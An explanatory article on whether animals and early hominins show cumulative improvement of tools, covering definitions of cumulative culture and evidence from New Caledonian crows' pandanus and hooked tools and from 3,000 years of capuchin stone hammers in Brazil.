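# Tool use without cumulative improvement in animals and early hominins

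## What does it mean for tools to improve cumulatively?

Toolmaking is an old skill and is not unique to humans. New Caledonian crows make hooked tools from plant stems. Capuchin monkeys in Brazil and some chimpanzees in West Africa crack nuts with stones. Hominins, the members of the human lineage after it split from that of chimpanzees, were knocking sharp flakes off stones about 3.3 million years ago. For well over a million years, some of them made handaxes, which are stones flaked on two faces around a long axis to give a cutting edge.

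Living toolmakers other than humans do not dominate their habitats. At Gombe in Tanzania, where Jane Goodall described chimpanzees using sticks and stems as tools in the 1960s, the monkeys together weigh nearly 26 times as much as the chimpanzees, according to *Insights into human evolution from 60 years of research on chimpanzees*. The monkeys can live on coarser food, which seems to be a greater advantage there than skill at probing for termites. On an equal area of countryside outside the park, people weigh more than three times as much as all of Gombe's primates combined. Skilled toolmakers existed for millions of years before one species came to dominate the others with the help of technology, and it is unclear what made the difference.

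The usual answer is that human technology improves from generation to generation, unlike earlier technologies and those of other animals. According to Derex's *Cumulative Culture* (2026), the psychologist Michael Tomasello and colleagues introduced the term *cumulative culture* for this in 1993. Derex also concedes that the field still lacks a clear and consistent definition, which causes much of the disagreement over which animals have cumulative culture.

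### Tools, learning and culture

Cracking a walnut with a stone from the garden path is *tool use*. *Tool manufacture* means altering an object to make it work as a tool, such as straightening a paper clip to press a router's reset button. Most capuchin hammers are unaltered stones, but crows have to make their hooks.

An *innovation* is a new behaviour or design that an individual arrives at without copying it. A child who discovers alone that a damp fingertip picks up the last crumbs on a plate has innovated, even if many children discovered it before her. *Social learning* is learning from watching others or from handling what they have made, as when a new employee watches a colleague to see how the coffee machine works. Imitation is only one form of it. *The growing methodological toolkit for identifying and studying social learning and culture* (Whiten and Rutz, 2025) describes forms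 ranging from merely paying attention to a spot because another animal is busy there to copying a whole structured procedure.

*Copying fidelity* is how accurately a skill or design passes from one individual to the next. A bread recipe that lists weights in grams can be copied more accurately than one that calls for "some flour, until it feels right."

*Culture* is behaviour that the members of a group share and pass on by social learning. For example, the number of kisses friends exchange in greeting varies from one part of France to another. This definition includes behaviour in monkeys and whales, which some scholars resisted. *The evolution of the concepts of 'primate culture' in Western science* (Hansen and Fuentes, 2026) traces the broad sense to the Japanese primatologist Kinji Imanishi. In 1952 he kept the Japanese word *bunka* for human culture and used *karachua*, a phonetic rendering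 of the English word, for learned behaviour passed on within any group of animals living together. Decades later, the anthropologists Sherwood Washburn and Burton Benedict still objected that animals without language could not have culture in the human sense. The broad definition is now widely accepted, and the debate over what sets humans apart has shifted to cumulative culture.

### Two standards

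*What is cumulative cultural evolution?* (Mesoudi and Thornton, 2018) identifies four conditions that nearly all definitions in use share: an individual changes a behaviour or a product, others pick up the change by social learning, the change improves performance, and the cycle repeats, producing successive improvements. Together these conditions form the weak definition. The last one excludes some cultural behaviour. Meerkat pups, for example, learn from adults to eat hard-boiled eggs, a food that experimenters introduced, but nobody has seen the habit develop further, so it is not cumulative culture.

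Homing pigeons, on the other hand, meet all four conditions. In an experiment by Takao Sasaki and Dora Biro, a single bird learned a route home over 12 flights and then flew it 12 times with a bird that did not know it. The experimenters then replaced the more experienced bird with a newcomer, and repeated this for five "generations". By the end, these chains flew shorter routes than lone birds or unchanging pairs that made the same journey repeatedly. The improvement is limited, though, because no route home is shorter than a straight line.

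Under the strict definition, cumulative culture must also produce behaviours that, in the words of the anthropologists Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, "no single human individual could invent on their own". Their example is the knowledge that allows the !Kung San to live in the Kalahari, including how to find water in the dry season and how to make bows and arrow poison.

An invented example shows how far apart the weak and strict definitions are. Suppose some villagers want apples from branches that nobody can reach. One woman knocks some down with a stick. Her neighbour sees this and uses a longer stick. Their children all use long sticks, and one of them trims off the side shoots so that the stick stops catching in the leaves. A generation later, somebody leaves a fork at the tip, which twists apples off without bruising them. The weak definition concerns how a tool came about, and the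 forked pole meets it because each change brought in more good apples, others copied it, and the next change built on it. The strict definition concerns how hard the tool would be to come by in any other way. The pole fails it, even though the village took two generations to develop it, because an adult who had never seen a picking pole would very likely make a similar one by herself after a few autumns in the orchard.

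Whether a tool counts as cumulative culture also depends on whose ability to invent it is the standard. *Young children fail to generate an additive ratchet effect* reports that none of 40 four-year-olds asked to build something very tall came up with an efficient tripod structure, though four-year-olds could build one after an adult showed them how. The tripod therefore depends on culture for four-year-olds, but an adult might well invent it unaided, in which case it would not be cumulative culture for the species.

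The claim that only humans have cumulative culture is two claims, one under the weak definition and one under the strong. *Cumulative culture in nonhumans* reports that Lewis Dean and colleagues reviewed the behaviour of wild animals, mostly primates, for direct evidence of growing complexity and for behaviour that an individual could not have invented alone. They found no non-human species that met these criteria. In *Untenable propositions and alternative avenues*, Thornton and Mesoudi call human uniqueness an untenable proposition, and the pigeon evidence supports them under the weak definition.

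Neither standard fully captures what is unusual about human technology. Mesoudi and Thornton list further features that researchers have so far seen only in humans. Inventions depend on earlier inventions, split into separate lines, recombine, and take on new functions, and some create new needs, as the motor car did for rubber tyres. In an earlier paper, *Human cumulative culture and the exploitation of natural phenomena*, Derex drew a related distinction between improving a tool that exploits a given set of natural phenomena, such as by lengthening an apple pole, and bringing new phenomena into use, such as by poisoning an arrow. Thomas Morgan and Marcus Feldman call culture open-ended if it can continue in this way without reaching a limit.

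### Ratchets and latent solutions

Tomasello compared accumulation to a ratchet, a device whose angled teeth let a wheel turn forwards but not backwards. In the *ratchet effect*, a group keeps an improvement until somebody adds the next one. If the villager who thought of the forked tip dies before anyone copies it, the village is back to the plain pole and someone has to invent the fork again. Copying alone isn't enough, though, because perfect copying would preserve bad designs along with good ones. Derex stresses that learners also have to favour the variants that work, for instance by copying whoever comes home with the most apples.

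Some traditions may last for thousands of years without cumulative improvement. Tennie, Call and Tomasello (2009) argued in *Ratcheting up the ratchet* that chimpanzee traditions lie within a "zone of latent solutions". A *latent solution* is a behaviour that individuals can reinvent with no one to copy, and a species' zone is the full set of these behaviours.

Tennie, Bandini and colleagues (2020), in *The zone of latent solutions and its relevance to understanding ape cultures*, explain the idea with a party game. Players usually whisper a sentence down a line, each copying the one before, and after nine players "The fox jumps over the fence" may have turned into "chicken soup". In their variant, each player passes on only a tap on the shoulder, which prompts a separate helper behind the next player to whisper the original sentence in that player's ear. The sentence survives almost intact,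 and an onlooker would conclude that the players were excellent mimics, although no player copied it from another.

In the animal version, a young ape sees its elders busy at a spot with nuts and stones, gets interested, and works out the technique for itself. Social learning then affects how many individuals have the skill but not the form it takes. This would explain why local traditions exist and why they don't improve, since changes can't accumulate if nobody copies the technique's form. Researchers still dispute whether this is true of chimpanzees.

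The idea has limits, which its supporters partly accept. Tennie and colleagues accept that a tool form that stays the same for long periods may still be copied if it cannot easily be improved. Their example is the *lissoir*, a bone tool that Neanderthals used and that people still use today in much the same form. Mesoudi and Thornton object to the idea that the zone has an edge. They argue that how readily a lone individual finds a solution is a matter of degree, which researchers should measure.

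### What can show that a tool has improved

The most direct evidence of cumulative improvement is a dated sequence in which later versions do the job better than earlier ones. Whiten and Rutz report such a sequence for migration in North American bighorn sheep. Sheep that wildlife managers moved into areas where people had wiped out the old herds did not migrate at first, but over decades they came to follow the spring grass uphill, going further and timing it better. With tools, archaeologists usually have to measure complexity instead of performance, and the measures disagree. Vaesen and Houkes (2017), in *Complexity and technological evolution*, collected nine definitions of technological complexity. They give the example of the one-piece wooden spears from Schöningen in Germany, which are simple by a count of parts and fairly easy to make, but take great skill and knowledge of the prey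 to use. They conclude that the data, which come from a small, unrepresentative set of technologies, neither support nor undermine a general trend towards complexity.

The most common evidence for culture in animals comes from maps of which populations make which tools. If one population makes a tool that another lacks, and researchers can rule out genes and local conditions as the cause, they attribute the difference to culture. They can never rule out every genetic or environmental cause, and even a sound map shows only that groups differ, not which version of a tool came first or whether any version is an improvement.

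The strict definition instead calls for giving the raw materials to individuals who have never seen the tool and seeing whether they invent it. Success shows that they didn't need to copy it. Failure is much weaker evidence that they did, because a test lasts a few hours, while animals in the wild have a lifetime to discover the tool. The test hardly works for humans, since every volunteer already knows many of other people's inventions.

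Experimenters can also try to produce accumulation. In a transmission chain, one participant makes something, such as a paper aeroplane, and the next studies it and makes another. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs* reviews such work with human participants and reports that accumulation is more likely when participants can teach or talk, and in larger or partly connected groups. A chain can show that accumulation is possible under the conditions of the experiment, but not that it happened in a wild population. *Experimental assessment of capacities for cumulative culture* adds that accumulation is hard to test because it involves whole groups over many rounds of transmission.

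### The stone record, and a measure of dominance

For hominins, the evidence is mostly stone tools, because wood and fibre rarely survive. Archaeologists group the early stone tools into a few broad technologies, whose dates they revise as they find new sites.

| Technology | Approximate dates | What its makers did |
|---|---|---|
| Lomekwi | 3.3 million years ago | Struck large, rough flakes; a single site in Kenya |
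| Oldowan | from about 2.6 million years ago, perhaps earlier | Struck simple sharp flakes from stone cores |
| Acheulean | about 1.76 million to roughly 200,000 years ago | Made handaxes, along with flakes |
| Middle Stone Age | in Africa, from at least 400,000 years ago | Shaped a core in advance so that it gave a flake of a planned form |

The date for the Middle Stone Age comes from *A modern human range expansion ~300,000 years ago explains Neandertal origins*. These technologies overlap in time, and some regions kept an old one long after others had adopted newer ones. Jonathan Paige and Charles Perreault place the start of rapid accumulation at around 600,000 years ago, according to Arizona State University's *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (2024). If they are right, more than four-fifths of the sequence had passed before rapid accumulation began.

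Comparing this record with the rise of humans requires a measurable definition of *ecological dominance*. Here it means a species' lasting ability to spread across habitats and to determine what happens to other species there. Geographic range measures the spread. Perreault compiled range maps for nearly 6,000 land mammals, and Arizona State University's *How humans took over the planet* (2026) puts the human range at about 51 million square miles (132 million square kilometres). The gray wolf has the next largest range, half that size, according to Scientific American's *Humans conquered the planet 300 times faster than genetic evolution can explain*. Range alone can mislead, since a widespread animal may have little influence on other species.

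Human dominance also looks recent when measured by body mass. *The global biomass of mammals since 1850* (2025) estimates that in the 1850s wild mammals weighed about 200 million tonnes, roughly as much as people and their domesticated mammals together. According to the Weizmann Institute's account of the same research, people and their domesticated mammals now weigh about 1,100 million tonnes, while wild mammals, on land and at sea, have fallen to about 60 million.

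Humans' power to decide what happens to other species shows most plainly in which ones they kill or capture. Darimont, Cooke and colleagues (2023), in *Humanity’s diverse predatory niche and its ecological consequences*, found that people use 14,663 of the 46,755 vertebrate species they examined. Over equal areas, people use about 5 to 300 times as many species as other wide-ranging predators do. These figures describe an industrial world with trawlers and a pet trade. Darimont and colleagues cite a separate analysis of hunting by present-day subsistence peoples, which counted 504 prey species.

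Only some of this applies to the distant past. Nobody can measure the total weight of the hominins alive a million years ago, but fossils and stone tools show where they lived, and the disappearance of other animals can sometimes be a sign of their influence. Evidence of both a wide range and an influence on other animals appears surprisingly early. *Homo erectus* had spread from Africa as far as Java well over a million years ago, and *Brain expansion in early hominins predicts carnivore extinctions in East Africa* links the loss of carnivores there to hominins who were becoming more intelligent and competing for the same food, eventually with better tools.

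## How good are New Caledonian crows at making tools, and have their tools improved?

New Caledonian crows live in the forests of New Caledonia, a French territory in the south-west Pacific, mostly on the main island, Grande Terre, and the smaller island of Maré. They eat fruit, snails, lizards and carrion, and hunt grubs and insects in dead wood and between leaves, where their bills cannot reach. According to *A complex adaptive system may be essential for cumulative modifications* (Hunt and Uomini, 2016), a few of the larvae that bore into dead candlenut trees supply a crow's energy for a day, so a crow that is good with tools can live well.

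Some of the tools are plain sticks. Others have a hook, and New Caledonian crows are the only animals besides humans that researchers have seen making hooks in the wild. The crow usually picks a forked twig and snaps off one branch of the fork, leaving a short stump. It then breaks off the other branch just below the fork, strips the leaves and side shoots, and shapes the stump into a pointed hook with its bill. ScienceBlog's *Crows keep special tools extra safe* quotes the biologist Christian Rutz as saying that crows extract prey up to ten times faster with hooked tools than with plain ones on some tasks. Klump, St Clair and Rutz found in *New Caledonian crows keep 'valuable' hooked tools safer than basic non-hooked tools* that crows also take better care of hooked tools between uses.

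The other main material is the leaf of the pandanus, or screw pine, a long blade with barbs along its edges. A crow nips into the edge, rips along the grain, and frees the strip with a second cut. The barbs serve as hooks if they point away from the working tip. Crows make these strips in three designs. *Wide tools* and *narrow tools* are the same width throughout. To make a *stepped tool*, the crow cuts and rips, then cuts deeper and rips again, up to four times, so that the strip widens from a thin tip to a sturdy end, which the crow holds in its bill.

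Each strip leaves a gap of the same shape, called a *counterpart*, in the leaf. Crows rarely trim a strip after removing it, so the counterpart shows the shape of the finished tool. Counterparts last for about four years, until the leaf decays, so a stand of pandanus trees holds a record of several years of toolmaking, including tools that nobody saw a crow make.

### How inventive is a single crow?

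Experiments suggest that individual crows are inventive, although the most famous experiment is now weaker evidence than it once seemed. If the crows' tools have improved little, a lack of invention is therefore probably not the reason.

In 2002 Alex Weir and colleagues at Oxford reported that a captive crow named Betty had bent a straight piece of garden wire into a hook and used it to lift a small bucket of food out of a tube. Her mate had flown off with the ready-made hook. Wild crows were not known to bend their tools, so Betty seemed to have invented the solution on the spot. According to *Can hook-bending be let off the hook?*, most children cannot solve the same task until they are about eight.

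Rutz, Sugasawa and colleagues (2016), in *Tool bending in New Caledonian crows*, offered a simpler explanation for Betty's wire bending. She had spent her early life in the wild, so she may have been using a routine she already had. In their study, 18 wild-caught crows in field aviaries made 85 hooked stick tools, and ten of the crows also bent the shafts. Most held the stick underfoot and pulled with the bill, but one wedged it upright in a hole and pulled it sideways, as Betty had done with her wire. Colbourne and Auersperg (2025), in *The flexible, the stereotyped and the in-between*, reply that Betty would still have had to apply the routine to an unfamiliar material and for a new purpose, since wild crows bend the handle and not the hook. Rutz and colleagues point out that the Oxford team could have helped settle the matter by giving Betty a task she could solve with straight wire, to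 see whether she bent it anyway.

A better case for invention comes from a tool that no wild crow makes. von Bayern, Danel and colleagues (2018), in *Compound tool construction by New Caledonian crows*, put food inside a transparent box and gave eight crows hollow and solid rods that were all too short to reach it. After less than six minutes of handling the pieces, four of the birds pushed a solid rod into a hollow one and used the longer tool to get the food out. These birds began with a joined tool in 79 per cent of trials when the food was far away, against 29 per cent when a single rod could reach it. This is suggestive at best, because it rests on four birds and the difference was statistically significant for two of them. Given even shorter pieces, a male named Mango built working tools from three parts and sometimes joined four. Gruber, Schiestl and colleagues (2019), in *New Caledonian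 Crows Use Mental Representations to Solve Metatool Problems*, found that crows can also plan three actions ahead when the stages of a problem are out of sight of one another.

New habits also appear outside such experiments. *Innovative pandanus-tool folding by New Caledonian crows* (Hunt, Abdelkrim and colleagues, 2007) describes two distantly related males from the same place on Maré that folded their pandanus strips into a boomerang-like shape before using them, always in the same way. A habit shared by two birds is much less than a new local design, but it shows that new techniques arise.

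Skill with sticks is also fairly common in the crow family. Hawaiian crows develop it without a tool-using adult to watch. Rutz's team tested 104 of the 109 Hawaiian crows then alive, all in captivity, according to Popular Science's *Hawaiian Crows Discovered To Be Handy With Tools*. *Opportunistic Tool Use by Two Unexpected Corvid Species* (Giri and Garcia-Pelegrin, 2025) describes Sunda crows and house crows at Singapore Zoo getting food out of containers with a hooked stick, the first record of tool use in Sunda crows. Carrion crows do not normally use tools but can learn to. In an experiment discussed in *Stick dexterity in carrion crows* (Sugasawa, 2025), three of them became steadily more efficient at raking out pellets over as many as 2,000 trials. New Caledonian crows stand out because whole populations make tools to a standard local pattern, and the argument for cumulative improvement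 is based on those patterns.

### The survey of pandanus tools

Gavin Hunt, who first described the crows' toolmaking in the 1990s, and Russell Gray made that case in 2003. They had recorded the shapes of 5,550 pandanus tools at 21 sites from the gaps left in the leaves. Tools from the same site were very similar, even in their number of steps, but the usual design differed between sites. Hunt and Gray could not link these differences to altitude or any other obvious feature of the surroundings.

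Hunt and Gray then mapped where crows make each of the three designs. According to Science News Explores' *Better tools for techno crows*, the areas overlap, with crows making all three designs in one zone, two in another, and only one elsewhere. Continuous, overlapping areas fit better with one practice that spread across the island and changed as it went than with three unrelated inventions, which would more likely have left a patchwork. Crows also start each design the same way, with a cut into the leaf edge and a rip along the grain. Hunt and Gray concluded that the three designs had a common origin and that crows had built the complicated one on a simpler one.

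Every counterpart in the survey was at most a few years old, so the survey could not show which design came first. Hunt and Uomini argue that the wide tool is the most likely starting point, because it looks most like the strips that crows rip from pandanus leaves just to get at prey hidden at the base. Crows make wide tools in only a few places and seem to use them only in pandanus trees, whereas they make stepped tools at most sites and use them in trees generally. On this account, the stepped tool is a later, multi-purpose version.

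Hunt and Uomini also stress that crows do not make stepped tools by trimming wide ones. If they did, each bird might rediscover the improvement by modifying its own wide tools, and copying would not be needed to explain it. At many sites crows make only stepped tools, so young birds there do not start with the simpler design. Hunt and Uomini infer that crows almost certainly pass the stepped design from one generation to the next.

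The less making a stepped tool resembles making a wide one, the weaker the case that one developed from the other. Other researchers see the survival of the simple designs alongside the complicated one as evidence against cumulative change. Hunt and Uomini reasonably answer that people also keep old tools when the new ones do a different job. They concede that conclusive proof would require evidence that the crow or crows that invented the stepped tool already had experience with simpler ones. No such evidence exists, and it is hard to imagine how anyone could now obtain it.

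### Plants, genes and independent invention

Regional differences in the crows' hooked sticks may come partly from which plants grow nearby. In *Hook tool manufacture in New Caledonian crows* (2015), Klump, Sugasawa and colleagues gave seven crows eight stems each, ranging from green and bendy to woody and stiff. The birds made 42 tools from the 56 stems, and the hooked ones came mostly from stems in the middle of the range. Klump and colleagues judged that evidence for material culture in these crows was still lacking.

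The plant explanation is weaker for pandanus tools, because crows cut several quite different shapes from the same kind of leaf, although the leaf does help keep the tools uniform by tearing in straight lines along its veins. Local needs are harder to rule out as an explanation. Hunt (2014), in *New Caledonian Crows' (Corvus moneduloides) Pandanus Tool Designs*, described three oversized narrow tools that may be good for deep holes, and suggested that the shapes of all the designs might be connected with their uses. If so, crows would have a reason to modify a tool. This would also weaken the 2003 argument against separate inventions, which relied partly on the lack of any link between the designs and the crows' surroundings.

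Genes could also produce uniform local tools. Some archaeologists, using bird behaviour as a model, propose this explanation for the handaxe. Abdelkrim, Hunt and colleagues (2012), in *Population Genetic Structure and Colonisation History of the Tool-Using New Caledonian Crow*, took DNA from the feathers of 136 crows. On Grande Terre, groups that lived farther apart differed more genetically, which suggests that young crows tend to settle near home. If genes fixed the form of the tools, the tools should differ more with distance too, but the average length of stepped tools showed no such trend across 18 sites.

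This result is only modest evidence against a genetic explanation, because the genetic trend comes from just five sites, the tool measurements come from a separate data set, and length is not the distinguishing feature of a stepped tool. The result also counts slightly against social learning. If young crows learn from their parents and then settle nearby, designs should spread much as genes do, and neighbouring sites should have similar tools.

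Each crow may instead work out the local design for itself. *The development of pandanus tool manufacture in wild New Caledonian crows* (Holzhaider, Hunt and Gray, 2010) summarises the main test of this idea, in which Ben Kenward and colleagues hand-raised four crows. All four were extracting food with sticks at around 70 days old. The two that had watched their human foster parents do it carried and inserted twigs more often, but they succeeded no earlier and were no better at it. Basic stick use therefore looks like a latent solution.

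When the four young crows received pandanus leaves a few weeks later, all of them tore off strips, and one used its strip as a probe on the first day. But none of the strips resembled a wild design, and the birds did not use the cutting and ripping technique of wild adults. In a separate test, four captive adults with no experience of pandanus made no tools from it.

These failures are what one would expect if the designs depended on copying, but captivity makes them hard to interpret. Holzhaider and colleagues kept adult crows in an aviary on Maré, where crows habitually make pandanus tools, and these adults also sometimes tore at the leaves aimlessly. If experienced toolmakers do this in a cage, a beginner's failure there is only weak evidence that the designs must be copied.

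### What do young crows copy?

Holzhaider and colleagues watched six young wild crows on Maré over two years, at feeding tables with meat in deep holes. They watched in person for about 1,790 hours and ran motion-triggered cameras for another 2,000 hours, which yielded about 30 hours of film of the young birds. The six crows made 615 pandanus tools in that time.

Young crows learn to make tools slowly. At first they rip at the leaves more or less at random. From about four months they cut and rip in a proper sequence, but the rips often fail to meet, so the strip stays on the leaf, or the bird makes its cuts in the wrong order and the barbs point the wrong way. Most can make a good tool at 10 to 12 months but do not reach adult speed until their second year or later. One crow, Cain, was still slower than his father at 28 months. Young crows can take this long to learn because their parents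 feed them. When Cain was between four and six months old, his father pulled out 192 pieces of meat in his presence and fed him 103 times.

Young crows came close when a parent was pulling out meat, and sometimes touched the tool, but they mostly watched tool-making from a distance. Until they were six months old, they mainly used tools that other crows had left behind. Of 94 such tools, at least 38 had come directly from a parent. The young crows did not reproduce their parents' movements. A female named Pandora usually made a wide tool with one long rip followed by a cut, while both of her young mostly made one with two rips that met in the middle.

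This suggests that a young crow may learn what a finished tool is like and then find its own way of making one. Jelbert, Hosking and colleagues (2018), in *Mental template matching is a potential cultural transmission mechanism*, tested whether crows can do this. They trained eight crows to drop pieces of paper into a vending machine for food, then rewarded only one size, either 40 by 60 millimetres or 15 by 25. Next they removed the samples and gave each bird a large sheet to tear pieces from. They rewarded half of these pieces at random, so the birds could not learn the right size during the test. After 20 pieces, they repeated the procedure with the other size.

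The crows tore pieces about two and a half times as large when the large card had been rewarded. Six of the eight birds showed the difference individually, and the two that did not were juveniles. An adult named Emma tore 39 of her 40 pieces closer in size to the rewarded card than to the other, and she sometimes trimmed a piece that was too long before using it.

The large card had more than six times the area of the small one, so the birds as a group reproduced the sizes only roughly. Jelbert and colleagues reasonably reply that card tears less predictably than pandanus. But the crows had to remember a size for only a short time and did not have to reproduce a tapering strip with several steps. They also did not learn from other crows in the experiment, so it shows an ability that could pass a tool design from parent to young, but not that crows use it this way.

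Researchers also disagree about whether crows could learn tool designs by copying finished tools alone. *How New Caledonian crows solve novel foraging problems* argues that social learning can explain the different tool types only if crows copy specific actions. Jelbert and colleagues report that captive crows that watched trained demonstrators open a puzzle box became more interested in the objects the demonstrators had handled but copied nothing else. If that holds in the wild, crows could inherit an improvement only by copying finished tools, so it would have to be visible in the tool itself. They could copy a strip with an extra step this way, but not a quicker or safer way of cutting it.

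*Development of cognition in corvids*, a 2026 review of the crow family, found only seven studies of how tool use develops, six of them on New Caledonian crows. The claim of cumulative improvement depends on the stepped tool. In the most detailed field study, Holzhaider and colleagues could not observe any young crow learning to make one, because the crows on Maré make wide tools and plain sticks instead.

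### How many improvements?

Even if Hunt and Gray's reconstruction is entirely correct, it includes only a few changes. Crows went from ripping leaves to making wide tools, and then stepped ones. Narrow tools and the addition of further steps might count as one or two more changes. The weak definition of cumulative culture also requires each change to improve performance, but Jelbert and colleagues note that researchers do not yet understand well how the pandanus designs differ in function. Hooked sticks clearly work better than plain ones, but they leave no counterparts, and there is little evidence that young crows learn to make them from others.

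Hunt and Gray's evidence is strong enough that we can't safely say crows have never improved a tool, but it doesn't show that improvement is ongoing. The design at a site can stay the same for decades, and the crows on Maré have had time to develop new designs. People there say that their forebears brought the crows from Grande Terre around 1900, and Abdelkrim and colleagues found the genetic evidence compatible with this. That allows for roughly 30 to 50 generations. Yet the tools that Holzhaider and colleagues describe on Maré, about a century after the birds arrived, are still simple. The founders may have brought the wide tool with them, or their descendants may have reinvented it, and it may be all that a crow on Maré needs.

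## What do 3,000 years of capuchin stone tools show?

Stone tools last far longer than the gaps that crows leave in pandanus leaves, so archaeologists can dig up and date the stones that some monkeys used to crack nuts and then left behind. The most informative sequence comes from bearded capuchins in north-eastern Brazil. Their hammers got bigger and then smaller again over 3,000 years, but there is no sign that the monkeys became better at opening any particular food.

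### How a capuchin cracks a nut

The monkey puts the nut on a flat rock, a log or a tree root, often in a pit worn by earlier blows. It stands on its hind legs, lifts a stone to face height or higher with both hands, and brings it down. The hammers at Fazenda Boa Vista, where capuchins open hard palm nuts, weigh 1.1 kilograms on average, according to *The fourth dimension of tool use* (Fragaszy, Biro and colleagues, 2013). That is about half the weight of an adult female, which weighs about 2 kilograms.

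*Tool skill impacts the archaeological evidence across technological primates* (Luncz, Slania and colleagues, 2024) compares wild capuchins, chimpanzees and long-tailed macaques that were given the same kinds of stone to crack local nuts. The capuchins ate 45 per cent of the nuts they tried, against 62 per cent for the chimpanzees and 94 per cent for the macaques. However, the capuchins' nuts were much harder, taking about 20 drops of a standard weight to break, while the others took four or fewer. Hitting harder probably makes a capuchin less accurate, and the nut flew off the anvil on about four in ten blows.

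Capuchins choose their hammers carefully. In *Selection of Effective Stone Tools by Wild Bearded Capuchin Monkeys* (2009), Visalberghi, Addessi and colleagues offered wild monkeys stones that differed in weight and in how easily they crumbled. The monkeys chose, carried and used the ones that worked. According to Discover, they picked the best stone more than 90 per cent of the time, and 85 per cent when the stones were the same size and differed only in weight. A monkey that touched a light stone dropped it almost at once and tried another.

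Within a population, capuchins usually use heavier stones for harder foods, but hardness is not the only factor. Fresh cashews are soft, yet those in Serra da Capivara National Park choose larger stones for them, apparently to avoid the caustic liquid inside, as Falótico, Valença and colleagues (2022) note in *Stone tools differences across three capuchin monkey populations*.

Young monkeys take years to learn this. At Fazenda Boa Vista they start opening broken pieces of the hard nuts at two or three, and they rarely manage a whole one before five. In an urban park with softer nuts, the first two youngsters to succeed were 19 and 26 months old. The last step they mastered was putting the nut down on the anvil, because capuchins tend to keep hold of their food.

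Juveniles at Fazenda Boa Vista watched about a quarter of the adults' cracking bouts from close by, and in more than half of those they picked up scraps. They also learn from what the adults leave behind. Fragaszy and colleagues followed 11 juveniles for about five hours each and found that they handled nuts and pounded things much more near an anvil than away from one, whether or not another monkey was cracking. Resende, Ballesteros-Ardilla and colleagues (2021) report in *Revisiting the fourth dimension of tool use* that as young monkeys drop irrelevant actions, such as rolling the nut, they become more likely to pick up a hammer that another monkey has just left.

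This is social learning, and adults leave the young durable tools. Good hammers are rare at Fazenda Boa Vista and too heavy for the young to carry, so a youngster would seldom find one beside a nut if adults had not brought it there. But the hammer is an unaltered stone of a suitable weight, so it does not give a young capuchin a design, as a parent's pandanus tool does for a young crow that picks it up. Any improvement would therefore have to be in how capuchins chose or handled stones. If nut cracking is a latent solution for capuchins, interest in the anvils and what lies around them might be enough to keep it going.

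### The dig at Serra da Capivara

*Primate archaeology* is the excavation of places where other primates used tools, combined with observation of living animals to interpret the finds. It began as a discipline in Côte d'Ivoire, at a chimpanzee site that archaeologists described in 2002. The capuchin site, Caju BPF2, is in Serra da Capivara, and monkeys still bring stones there to crack cashews. Falótico, Proffitt and colleagues excavated 67 square metres of it, up to 77 centimetres deep, and reported the work in *Three thousand years of wild capuchin stone tool use* (2019). They left the hammers on the surface because the monkeys were still using them.

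The excavators recovered 1,699 stones larger than two centimetres and identified 122 of them as capuchin tools. The sand looked the same all the way down, so they dug in slices five centimetres thick and used 16 radiocarbon dates from close to the tools to group the slices into four periods. The dates are in years before 1950, as is usual in radiocarbon work.

| Years before 1950 | What the monkeys left | What they were probably cracking |
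|---|---|---|
| about 2,993 to 2,422 | Small, light, heavily battered hammers; no large anvils | Small foods that break easily, such as seeds |
| about 640 to 565 | Hammers not significantly different in size from those before or after; more anvils | Still mainly small foods |
| about 257 to 27 | The largest hammers; many large anvils and pieces of anvil | Foods harder than cashews |
| Recent | Hammers smaller than in the previous period but larger than the oldest ones, stained by cashews | Cashews, often on tree roots and branches |

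Falótico and colleagues estimate that the sequence covers about 450 generations of capuchins, "not necessarily continuous". The three older periods together last less than 900 years, and the site has no dated tools from the nearly 1,800 years between the first and the second. The University of Glasgow's announcement of the results, *First example of long-term tool-use variation outside of the human lineage* (2019), says the monkeys used bigger stones from 2,500 to 300 years ago. The excavated tools do not support that, because hammers from about 600 years ago were not significantly bigger than the oldest ones. The change to bigger stones came at some unknown point between the oldest period and about 300 years ago.

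The cause is also unknown. Groups of capuchins with different food preferences may have come to the site at different times, or one group may have changed its habits. Cashew trees may also have been missing from the site for a while. Proffitt thought the changes probably reflected local vegetation, according to Archaeology's *3,000 Years of Capuchin Monkeys’ Tool Use Studied* (2019).

Residue survives only on the recent stones, so the older foods in the table are inferred from the size of the hammers and the damage to them, and size can be misleading. When Falótico, Valença and colleagues compared three living populations, the average weight of the hammers did not correspond to the hardness of the food. All three populations pound jatobá pods, which were about equally hard at each site. For these pods, the monkeys of Chapada dos Veadeiros used hammers averaging 1,011 grams, while the other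 two populations used hammers averaging 249 and 353 grams. The first figure is based on only four hammers, but the difference may mean that local habit affects tool size even when the food is the same.

### Why a bigger hammer is not an improvement

The capuchins' hammers seem to have changed to suit the food without improving. A heavy stone is better for a hard nut but wastes effort on a seed, and the hammers got smaller again when the monkeys turned to cashews. In every period the monkeys used the same method, bringing an unaltered stone down on food that lay on something hard. The finds therefore don't meet even the weak definition of cumulative culture.

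Improvement would have shown up as better tools for the same food. For example, the monkeys might have started fetching tougher stones for their cashews from beyond the streambed 25 metres away, or one of them might have begun chipping a hollow in the hammer to hold the nut in place. Hammers from later layers would then need to have the hollow too, and eventually a better version of it.

The oldest hammers at the site are the most battered. Falótico and colleagues think the likelier explanation is that the earlier monkeys cracked smaller food, which makes a hammer hit the anvil more often. The later monkeys might instead have had better aim, since skill also affects wear. In the experiment by Luncz and colleagues, the accurate macaques marked less than 2 per cent of the surface of their hammers, while the chimpanzees, whose nuts were about as easy to crack, marked 9 per cent. To tell the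 two explanations apart, archaeologists would need to compare hammers from layers in which they knew the food was the same.

### Sharp edges that the monkeys don't use

Capuchins in Serra da Capivara also make sharp-edged stone flakes that resemble the earliest hominin technology. *Wild monkeys flake stone tools* (Proffitt, Luncz and colleagues, 2016) showed that the monkeys repeatedly knock off these flakes when they pound cobbles set in a cliff face with other cobbles. The researchers examined 111 broken stones, according to the University of Oxford's *Monkeys are seen making stone flakes so humans are ‘not unique’* (2016). About half of the flakes had the curved, shell-like fracture that archaeologists had associated with deliberate flaking by hominins. The monkeys may be after lichen or powdered silicon, a trace nutrient. None of them tried to cut or scrape anything with a flake.

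Accidental flaking is common. *Flake production* (Proffitt, de Sousa Medeiros and colleagues, 2025) describes 357 pieces of stone collected from 11 places where another species, the yellow-breasted capuchin, cracks nuts in the Brazilian state of Minas Gerais. More than nine in ten were flakes and fragments that came off the tools. The paper compares them with stones that macaques in Thailand broke while cracking oil palm nuts, and with hominin tools. Wherever monkeys pound with fine-grained, even-textured stone, they leave sharp flakes.

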